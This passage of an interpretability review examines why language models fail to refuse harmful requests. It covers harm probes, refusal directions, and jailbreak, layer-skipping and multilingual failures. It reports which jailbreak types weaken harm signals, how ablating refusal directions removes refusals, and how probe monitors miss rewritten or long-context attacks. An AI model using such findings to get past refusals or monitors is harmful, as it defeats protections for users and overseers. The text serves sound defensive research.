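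A better test would hold the token fixed and vary harm while the response stays the same. Zhao and colleagues came close to this with their fine-tuned models. At the last closing token, they took the average activation on harmful prompts that the models now accepted and subtracted the average on accepted harmless prompts. The models answered both groups, so a difference in response can't explain the resulting direction. Adding that direction to harmless prompts still produced refusals, and they concluded that fine-tuning had left the refusal representation in place. The result also means that activations at the closing token differ between harmful and harmless prompts even when the model answers both. Harm may dominate at one token and refusal at the other, but each token carries both. Zhao and colleagues allow for this, and describe their paper as an "existence proof" that the two are separable.

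Steering results are also hard to interpret because a long enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model. In Reblitz-Richardson's reply-inversion test, the harm direction changed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1 8B. But in a second Llama run, which gave all the vectors the same length and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction changed no replies, though it did push them toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result alone. The second run doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding, which was for Llama 3, a different version of the model. But they compared their two directions with each other and not with random vectors of equal length, so their finding still needs that control.

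### What the decision uses in different models

Recognition could fail to produce refusal because the decision uses only part of what the model represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo with 42 pairs of requests that had similar wording but differed in whether they were acceptable. The experiment copied activations from one request in a pair into the model's run on the other, restricting the copy to k directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The measure was the share of the full effect that the restricted copy reproduced:

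$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying the full activation}}$$

As the number of copied moral directions (k) rose from 1 to 3, 8 and 16, their share of the effect on OLMo's moral judgment rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. Their share of the effect on refusal rose from 0.03 to 0.27, then stayed roughly flat at 0.22 and 0.24. Copying a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and on information outside the moral directions, which supplied about 76 percent of the effect.

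The evidence for a difference between refusal and judgment is still weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and the paper estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The experiment also measured movement along a refusal direction instead of actual refusals. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17 percent of even the most serious requests, so there was little refusal behavior to measure.

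In Llama, by contrast, copying the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. The Qwen result, based on 19 pairs, was inconclusive, and the tests on GPT-OSS were only correlational.

Ablating a refusal direction, or removing it from the weights, also affected the models differently. It cut refusals from 57.5 percent to zero in OLMo and from 100 percent to zero in Qwen, with little effect on moral judgment. In Llama, it cut refusals only from 90 to 47.5 percent, and accuracy on moral-judgment questions fell from 75 to 60.4 percent. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75 percent. Recognition and refusal may therefore be harder to separate in Llama than in OLMo or Qwen.

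### Prompts recognized as harmful and still answered

Some systems save computation by letting a model skip layers for some tokens. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested FlexiDepth, which can skip any of the last 16 of Llama-3 8B's 32 layers. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, FlexiDepth raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.33 to 41.67 percent. Because the skipping starts at layer 17, Li and Harris could check whether the model had already recognized the harm by then.

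Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer on the last input token. The layer 16 probe had an AUROC of 0.946. At layer 20, 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored on the harmful side but still received harmful answers. Such failures are common in this setting, but calculating what share of all failures were action failures would require the total number of harmful answers among the 200 prompts and the share of harmless prompts that scored on the harmful side.

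The researchers then changed whether a single later layer ran. In one case, the layer-16 probe strongly marked a request for a fake news report as harmful. The model refused when layer 21 ran and complied when that layer was skipped. Skipping one layer turned refusal into compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer did the reverse in one. Another 170 refusals did not change. The seven cases are few, but they are stronger evidence than a probe alone. Changing a later layer does not affect the prompt's activations at layer 16, so the probe's result there was the same in both runs and can't explain the different answers.

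When the model ran all its layers while processing the prompt, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell to 9.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent when it did so only while writing its answer. Much of the computation that turns recognition into refusal evidently happens before the answer begins. But refusals of harmless questions also rose, from 12 to 27.6 percent.

The probe detected harmfulness at the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues had found that prompts cluster by whether the model refuses them. Both results can be true because cluster scores mostly reflect the largest difference between groups, whereas a trained probe can detect a smaller one.

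### Whether jailbreaks hide the harm

A jailbreak changes a prompt so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Zhao and colleagues applied their detector to three types of successful jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the detector still labeled harmful.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense text added at the end | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
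| Role-play or similar template | 100 | 100 | 53.5 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

Nonsense text usually suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place. Persuasion often led the detector to score the prompt as harmless, perhaps because it rewrites the request itself. The pattern also depends on the model. In Qwen2, templates led the detector to score prompts as harmless more often than persuasion did.

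By contrast, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that, in most of the seven models they compared, successful jailbreaks lowered the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and small in MPT 7B. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, and derived the direction by contrasting each harmful request with a harmless version that kept most of its words.

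The type of prompt explains only part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues found that the harm signal dropped for nonsense text and role-play too, where Zhao and colleagues usually found a strong one. The studies also used different measures. Ball and colleagues measured how far the signal fell compared with the same request without a jailbreak, while Zhao and colleagues checked whether the score stayed above zero. A score that falls from 0.4 to 0.1 would count as suppression in the first study and as recognition in the second.

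The two harmfulness directions may not measure the same thing either. Ball and colleagues validated theirs by showing that adding it to harmless questions caused refusals, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. Because activations near the closing tokens can reflect refusal, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction tokens. The drops became smaller in every model except MPT 7B. The original direction may have mixed harmfulness with refusal, but averaging over many tokens could also have diluted a real harm signal.

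A larger drop didn't mean a more successful jailbreak. Requests for poems produced some of the largest drops but succeeded only about a third of the time in Vicuna 13B. One role-play prompt produced a small drop in Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded more than 96 percent of the time.

Steering gave more direct evidence that the drop matters. Ball and colleagues computed a jailbreak vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging the change in activations it caused, then subtracted that vector while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100 to about 2 percent, compared with 66 percent for a random vector of the same length. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors before subtracting them, the success rate was 48 percent. Nearly half of the protection in Vicuna therefore came from the harmfulness direction, or from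 refusal mixed into it. In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness direction raised the success rate only from 4.5 to 6.6 percent, so the protection must have come mostly from something else. Ball and colleagues accept that some jailbreaks may work even though the model recognizes the harm.

Jailbreaks often seem to weaken the harm signal, but many leave enough of it for a detector to find. Neither study used harmless requests inside the same jailbreak as a baseline, which would be fairer because the jailbreak text can shift the activations whatever the request is about.

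### A procedure for classifying failures

An investigator can combine these measurements as follows.

1. Read the full answers to confirm that the model gave harmful help. Then ask it to restate or translate the requests. If it can't, as may happen in a language with little training data, it probably failed to understand them, which makes a representation failure likely.

2. Collect harmful and harmless prompts in the setting where refusal failed, with the same language and format and similar wording. Include harmful prompts that the model refused, if there are any.

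3. Measure the harm score at the last user token, using a harmfulness direction from a setting where refusal works. Compare the failed prompts with the harmless prompts from the new setting, because the change of setting may have moved every score.

4. If the scores overlap, train a new probe in the new setting and test it on prompts that it has not seen. A low score may only mean that the original examples were too narrow. Zhao and colleagues' detector caught just 31.7 percent of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, when it used Llama 3's activations. On another unfamiliar test set, about 50 relevant examples improved it greatly.

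5. Measure the projection onto the refusal direction at the last closing token, and compare it with refused and answered prompts. If it is high but the model still complies, follow it through the reasoning and the answer to find where the refusal disappears.

6. Test the diagnosis by intervening. If the harm score is low, add the harmfulness direction to the user's tokens, with random vectors of the same length as a control. A refusal then suggests that the missing harm signal caused the failure. If the harm score is normal, leave the earlier layers alone and change only later computation, as Li and Harris did. Adding the refusal direction settles little, because it can make a model refuse almost anything.

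Researchers also need to test the intervention in the ordinary setting first. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer of OLMo, refusals rose from 62 to 78 percent, although removing a refusal direction from the weights had eliminated them.

| Harmful and harmless prompts separate at the last user token | Refusal projection at the last closing token | Classification |
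|---|---|---|
| No, even with a new probe | Low | Representation failure |
| Only with a new probe | Low | Action failure by definition, though later layers may be unable to use this form of the harm signal |
| Yes | Low | Action failure before the answer begins |
| Yes | High | Action failure during the reasoning or the answer |

The classification applies most safely to groups of prompts. Suppose a cutoff on the harm score flags 90 percent of refused harmful prompts and 10 percent of harmless prompts in the new setting. It also flags 70 of 100 harmful prompts that the model answered. If recognized prompts score like the refused ones and unrecognized prompts score like the harmless ones, the recognized share p satisfies

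$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.7$$

which gives p = 0.75. About 75 of the failures would then be action failures and 25 representation failures, but the cutoff can't reliably sort the individual prompts. A prompt that scores near the cutoff should stay unclassified until an intervention on that prompt provides better evidence.

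## Checking that a harm probe reads harm and not wording

Every step of that procedure relies on a harm score, but a prompt can score high for reasons unrelated to harm. If most of the harmful training prompts begin with "How to" and few of the harmless ones do, a probe can separate the two groups by phrasing alone. An investigator who used such a probe on a harmful prompt that the model failed to refuse might report that the model recognized the harm, when the probe had only detected the phrasing.

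### Bread recipes that look like bomb recipes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from one of two public test sets. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same sources. The researchers then tested them on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless everyday instructions from Dolly. They summarize the drop in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed results show drops of 56 to 99 points on the harmful sets and 4 to 21 points on Dolly.

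The probes with the largest drops in accuracy may still have been able to rank the prompts by harm. One probe for Llama-3.1 70B was right on 0.5 percent of HarmBench prompts and 94.6 percent of Dolly prompts, so it labeled nearly everything harmless. It might still have scored most HarmBench prompts above most Dolly prompts, with both groups below its cutoff.

To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes labeled 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. Single words also affected the probes, which raised false alarms on 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set with questions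 such as how to kill a Python process.

This is strong evidence that the probes relied on instruction patterns and trigger words, but some of the substitutions were odd. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding replacements, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, and it's unclear how a model should represent such a request. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts as well would have been a useful comparison, because a probe that reads harm should still flag them.

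Alpaca also contains few harmless prompts that resemble requests for weapons, so the probes could separate harmful from harmless training prompts by phrasing alone. The experiments therefore show what these probes learned, but not whether the activations also contained a better signal of harm.

### Baselines that see only the text

The first control is a classifier that uses the prompt's words but not the model's activations. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which estimates from word counts how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Its accuracy on data like its training data was between 84 and 100 percent, and usually above 95. If a probe is no more accurate than this classifier, its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents more than wording. The probe may still detect something other than wording, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

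Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is more informative when the prompts' words don't give away the answer. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about a Python process and in one about a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four pretrained models and always tested them on types of prompt that were missing from the training data. The probes' AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. On this test, the probes detected something that character counts missed.

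An even simpler baseline scores each prompt by its number of characters. On XSTest, this length baseline had an AUROC of 0.508, so length barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. An AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction would be a warning, because a probe can learn to treat either longer or shorter prompts as harmful. The investigator should then compare prompts of similar length. This matters most for jailbreaks, where the added text can make every harmful prompt longer than the harmless ones.

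### Harmless requests on the same topic

Hard negatives can share a harmful prompt's vocabulary, its topic or both. A question about killing a Python process shares a word with a question about murder but is about software. A harder test uses a legitimate request on the same subject as the harmful one.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built such pairs for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Difference-of-means probes trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on new prompts from those sets, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. The paper's first version, from July 2026, reported a lower 0.590 to 0.690 on 163 pairs. The revised version instead covers four sets with 450 pairs in total, and AUROC dropped for every model on every set.

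Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83 to 93 percent of the time. Suppose the harmful request scores 9 and the harmless one 8 in one pair, and they score 5 and 4 in a pair on a milder topic. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but the harmless request that scores 8 outranks the harmful one that scores 5, so the AUROC is only 0.75. Any cutoff low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless request that scores 8. A probe that mostly measures how dangerous a topic sounds would behave this way.

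Schwarz also set each cutoff to catch about 95 percent of the harmful prompts in the broad data, then tested it unchanged on the 70 pairs.

| Classifier trained on broad data | Harmful requests flagged (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means on activations | 94–100 | 69–99 |
| Other probes on activations | 20–67 | 0–21 |
| Word or character counts | 73–79 | 66–80 |

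The difference-of-means probes flagged at most 1.2 percent of XSTest's safe prompts at the same cutoffs, so passing one set of hard negatives doesn't guarantee passing another. The word and character counts did worst at ranking, with AUROC falling from at least 0.976 on the broad data to between 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. Wording therefore can't explain all of the probes' remaining success.

For three of the models, Schwarz also trained new probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995. Probes trained on the 70 pairs still had an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other matched sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the pairs, but the original probes had learned a different signal from their broad training data.

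Even that result should be compared with a text baseline. A classifier trained on word and character counts from the same pairs reached about 0.955, so the pairs still contained clues in their wording. Schwarz also estimated how much activations added to text-only predictions. The estimate was slightly below zero, and its confidence intervals included zero. Language models drafted the pairs, and no second person checked the labels, although an automated judge agreed with 94.2 percent of them. The judge found that the two requests had the same general form in only 72.1 percent of pairs.

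Good hard negatives are therefore difficult to write even in English, and translation can undo the matching.

### New datasets and new models

Probes can also learn patterns specific to one dataset, so the next control tests them on prompts from a source not used in training. A researcher with several datasets can leave out each one in turn. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which this test gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.16 lower than random splits of the same data.

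Tsatsos tested the XSTest-trained probes on OR-Bench, whose prompts were written differently. It includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama-3.1 8B, the probe's advantage over the text-only classifier was only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Testing that probe only on XSTest would have made it look much better than it was.

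Tsatsos applied each pretrained model's probe to two later versions of that model, the usual chat version and a distilled version that had learned to reason from text written by a stronger model. The probes ranked prompts about as well as they had on the pretrained models. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

This happened even though the harmfulness directions in the new models had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The effect of a rotation depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between the averages, measured in units of that spread, is

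$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the prompts vary equally in every direction of activation space, an old probe keeps a share cos θ of this separation after a rotation by θ. For an angle of 30 degrees, the share is about 87 percent. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would then fall to about 0.87, a small loss for what looks like a large rotation. The probes did slightly better than this in the distilled models, where they kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation.

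Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety, generally by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions from labels such as whether the prompt began with "How". The angle between two models' directions is therefore weak evidence that harm recognition has changed. Measuring the old probe's accuracy on the new model is a more direct test.

### A threshold fixed before the test

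AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but a claim that the model recognized a particular request as harmful also needs a cutoff on the probe's score. Investigators have to choose the cutoff before they see the test results. Otherwise they can adjust it until the failures look like the kind they expected.

Tsatsos's cutoffs transferred much worse than the rankings. At their default cutoff, the probes trained on the pretrained models flagged 59 to 81 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and no more than 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions. But they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 38 to 68 percent of those prompts when applied to the distilled models. Some of the harmless labels may be debatable, since they came from the benchmark's own moderation process.

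A cutoff chosen on XSTest failed in the opposite way. It caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those had lower scores. An investigator who used it to explain refusal failures on OR-Bench would have concluded that the model didn't recognize most of the toxic prompts as harmful. Ciphered text poses the same risk, since the cipher may shift the scores.

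The cutoff should therefore come from a separate calibration set. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold τ that minimized a weighted error on validation data:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here e is the error rate on one dataset and w is its weight. The Google DeepMind team gave false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. Attacks are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would affect many more people than there are attackers. None of the ordinary validation prompts were about coding and all of the ordinary test prompts were, so the team couldn't tune the cutoff to the test.

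Diagnosis requires different error weights, because mistaking an unrecognized request for a recognized one matters as much as the reverse. It also requires calibration prompts from the setting where refusal failed, excluding the failures under investigation.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts at a fixed cutoff. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.94. At a cutoff that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 30 percent of harmful ones.

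### Reading more than the last token

A probe can fail because it reads the wrong token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on the final token of plain prompts in Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo-3 7B. The probes detected about 95 percent of new harmful requests. When Doda put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, detection fell to 72.2 percent in Llama, 86.9 percent in Mistral and 63.6 percent in OLMo. Larger probes didn't reliably improve detection.

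Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In 279 of the jailbreaks missed at the end of the prompt, a program could locate the original request inside the template. The probes detected all 279 at the tokens of the request. On this account, the harm signal was present but could no longer be read from the final token.

That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because harmless prompts also produced high scores at some tokens. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every safe prompt in XSTest. Doda therefore looked at how activations changed over the course of the user's message. The method compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers and fits two statistical models of such sequences, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. For a sequence z of T tokens, the score is

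$$s(z) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z)\right]$$

A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful model better, and dividing by T keeps a prompt's length from raising its score. With a cutoff chosen on plain prompts, this method caught 90–94 percent of the jailbreaks that the final-token probes had missed. It flagged 6–15 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 23–36 percent. But those safe prompts were not in jailbreak templates, so the method may partly detect the templates. Harmless requests inside the same templates would test this.

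*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that final-token probes transferred worst, though its probes were meant to detect high-stakes conversations rather than harm. Every type of probe lost 0.20 to 0.28 AUROC on a new dataset. The two that used only the last token fell to about 0.69, while a probe that averaged over all tokens scored 0.774.

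Another remedy is to follow the user's message with an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. David and Fomin read the activations at the end of this instruction, then removed it so that the model's answer wouldn't change. On datasets left out of training, the instruction raised average AUROC by 0.038 in Llama-3.1 8B, 0.032 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.006 in Qwen3.5 9B.

In Llama and Gemma, asking the model to classify the input with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much as naming the real categories. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference in Llama. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore came from the classification format, although naming the real categories helped when the cutoff allowed few false alarms. David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, do not claim that their probe reads harm. Their method makes the probe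 a better alarm, but it also changes the activations that a diagnosis is supposed to explain.

Very long inputs cause a different problem, because averaging a probe's scores over the whole input hides a short harmful request. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −0.999. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests to carry out cyberattacks, including in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99.1 percent of the attacks in long prompts.

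The team's chosen probe instead takes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed only 3 percent of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary long prompts, even though the team trained it only on short ones. It also flagged 6.7 percent of the hard negatives chosen by security experts, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

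These results show that a carefully built probe can handle some changes in its input. But the chosen probe still missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives to avoid detection. When the team passed the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was wide. This is a reasonable design for an alarm, which can rely partly on vocabulary as long as it makes few mistakes. A claim about what Gemini recognized would need a comparison with text-only classifiers.

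### Why probe accuracy and refusal can disagree

A probe can detect harm well in a model that refuses poorly, because later layers may not use the information the probe reads. Tsatsos's probes worked on pretrained models, which have had no refusal training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found a harmfulness direction in 12 models, including some from which researchers had removed the refusal direction.

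The reverse happens when a probe learns the wrong part of the activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where the first is 1 if the prompt sounds like an instruction, the second is 1 if it is harmful, and each is 0 otherwise. A probe trained on harmful instructions and harmless small talk might read only the first number, while the model uses the second to decide whether to refuse. The probe would then miss a harmful request phrased as a story (0, 1), which the model refuses, and flag a request for a bread recipe (1, 0), which the model answers.

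Wang and colleagues report a real case of a poor probe on a capable model. They asked three of their models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of them, including prompts from datasets where the probes had failed. They conclude that the models can recognize harm but the probes don't capture it. However, the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and Dolly and were easy to recognize as safe, so a model that reacted only to alarming words could also have done well. Asking the models about the bread recipes would have been a better test.

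Ordinary typos can also mislead a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that they sharply rotate the activation at the affected token, even when the model interprets the user's intent correctly. The shift fades over the following tokens, so a probe can fail at the affected token and work at a later one.

A further check compares the probe with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set each probe's cutoff so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that cutoff, the probes caught no more harmful prompts than the refusals did. For a diagnosis, the most relevant figure is how many harmful prompts the probe catches among those the model answered. Even then, an investigator can't use the probe to predict which attacks will succeed, since *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that attention heads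 whose activations were best at ranking harmful intent were among the worst at ranking successful jailbreaks.

These disagreements affect both diagnoses in the previous section. A high harm score is evidence of an action failure only if the probe beats text-only classifiers on hard negatives from the setting where refusal failed. After a low score, the investigator should try new probes at several layers and token positions. Even if they all fail, the model may still hold the information in a form those probes can't detect.

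## Testing whether languages share one refusal direction

Researchers investigating a failure in Thai or Yoruba often use the refusal direction from English, where the model refuses reliably. This makes sense only if the same direction controls refusal in both languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025), a different group from the one behind *False Sense of Security*, tested this in 14 languages and concluded that the same direction usually controls refusal across them. The exceptions are the languages in which models refuse least.

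### The same prompts in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset by using Google Translate to translate the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 other languages, including German, Japanese, Arabic and Yoruba. Every language has the same 572 harmful test prompts, so differences in refusal can't come from the choice of requests, but they can still come from translation. When the researchers translated the prompts back into English, the similarity in meaning to the originals was 91.4 out of 100 for Dutch but 72.4 for Yoruba.

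They then translated the models' answers into English and used WildGuard, a chat moderation model, to classify each answer as compliance or refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that three models complied with before any intervention, for six of the languages.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
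| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model consistently refuses harmful prompts in it. They use the term loosely, because they highlight compliance rates above 10 percent as a concern but count Thai as safety-aligned even in Qwen, where its rate is above that level. Complying with a harmful prompt also doesn't always produce harmful content. After one intervention, Gemma agreed to a Korean request for a body-shaming campaign but wrote one that promoted a positive body image.

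### Ablating and adding borrowed directions

The researchers computed a refusal direction for each language as a difference of means, much as Arditi and colleagues had done in English. They adapted the refusal score to each language. In German, for example, it counted answers starting with "Ich" as refusals. They also used the score to drop harmful prompts that the model was more likely to answer than refuse.

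The first experiment ablated the English direction in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families while the models answered prompts in all 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in every safety-aligned language. It also rose in Yoruba, from 57 to 87 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

English might be a special case because models see so much of it in training, so the second experiment used directions from German, Chinese and Thai on the three models in the table. Each direction raised compliance to around 90 percent or more in the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well, but the Yoruba direction had little effect on most languages.

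The Yoruba result may be due to a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Llama refused only about 17 percent of harmful Yoruba prompts, so few could have passed the filter on refusal scores, and those few may be unusual. A direction computed from them could be inaccurate even if Llama's Yoruba refusals depend on the same direction as its English ones.

Adding the English, German or Thai direction also worked in most languages, bringing compliance with harmful prompts close to zero. The exception was Yoruba, where Gemma still complied with 28 percent of harmful prompts after the researchers added the English direction. They report these results only for harmful prompts, so it is unclear how many harmless ones the steered models would have refused.

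A "universal" refusal direction here means one that languages share within a single model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that a refusal direction transferred between English and Chinese in a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. The same direction had no measurable effect in a conventional language model, which writes from left to right.

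### Parallel directions and overlapping prompts

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to refusal directions being roughly parallel across languages. They compared each language's refusal direction with the differences of means from other languages at every layer and closing token. Cosine similarity was consistently high near the layer that had supplied the direction, such as around layer 12 in Llama.

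The interventions are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the cosine similarities are. Even when two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, ablating one leaves √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44 percent, of the other's length. Since ablating the English direction removed nearly all refusal in many languages, what remained of those languages' own directions can't have been enough to sustain it.

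If the directions are shared, why does refusal fail more often in some languages? Wang and colleagues' answer is that harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English, so the refusal signal is weaker. They measured the overlap with the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance is a to its own group and b to the other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest average score in all three models (0.496 in Llama, for example).

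But the silhouette scores don't explain the results for Yoruba. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.317 and German only 0.218, although the model complied with 83 percent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Qwen showed the same reversal, and Yoruba scored below German only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even when the groups are poorly separated. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the overlap that is supposed to cause the failures.

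Another problem is that the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts could be a consequence of the failure to refuse instead of its cause. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap in activations from the layer and closing token that gave the best refusal direction, where Zhao and colleagues had found that prompts group largely by whether the model refuses them. Harmful prompts that the model answers would therefore be closer to the harmless ones even if the model had recognized the harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "downstream" of that recognition.

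They did show that an activation's position at this layer affects the answer. In each of six languages, they computed a vector from refused to answered harmful prompts. Subtracting it from the activations of prompts that the models had answered cut compliance from 100 percent to between 0 and 25 percent. Adding it to those of refused prompts raised compliance from 0 to between 20 and 100 percent. This doesn't show how the answered prompts got to that position.

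Later findings about the overlap conflict. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and found that harmful and harmless prompts usually remained separable even where refusal failed. However, PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, and *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found much weaker separation in low-resource languages when harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

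### Three more languages and the ceiling effect

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so the poor transfer could have been specific to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

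The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model complied with after each direction was ablated.

| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

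In the last row, compliance on Tajik was 92 percent both before and after ablating the Tajik direction. The model already answered nearly everything, so ablation had little refusal left to remove. Because of this ceiling effect, the 92 percent is not evidence that the direction works well on Tajik.

Ivanova corrects for it by dividing the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

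$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where c is the compliance rate as a fraction. The English direction raised compliance on Tajik prompts by only 7.1 percentage points, but only 8 were available, so Δ is 0.89. The Belarusian direction reached 0.93 on English but only 0.13 on Bashkir. The Tajik direction's Δ on Tajik was zero.

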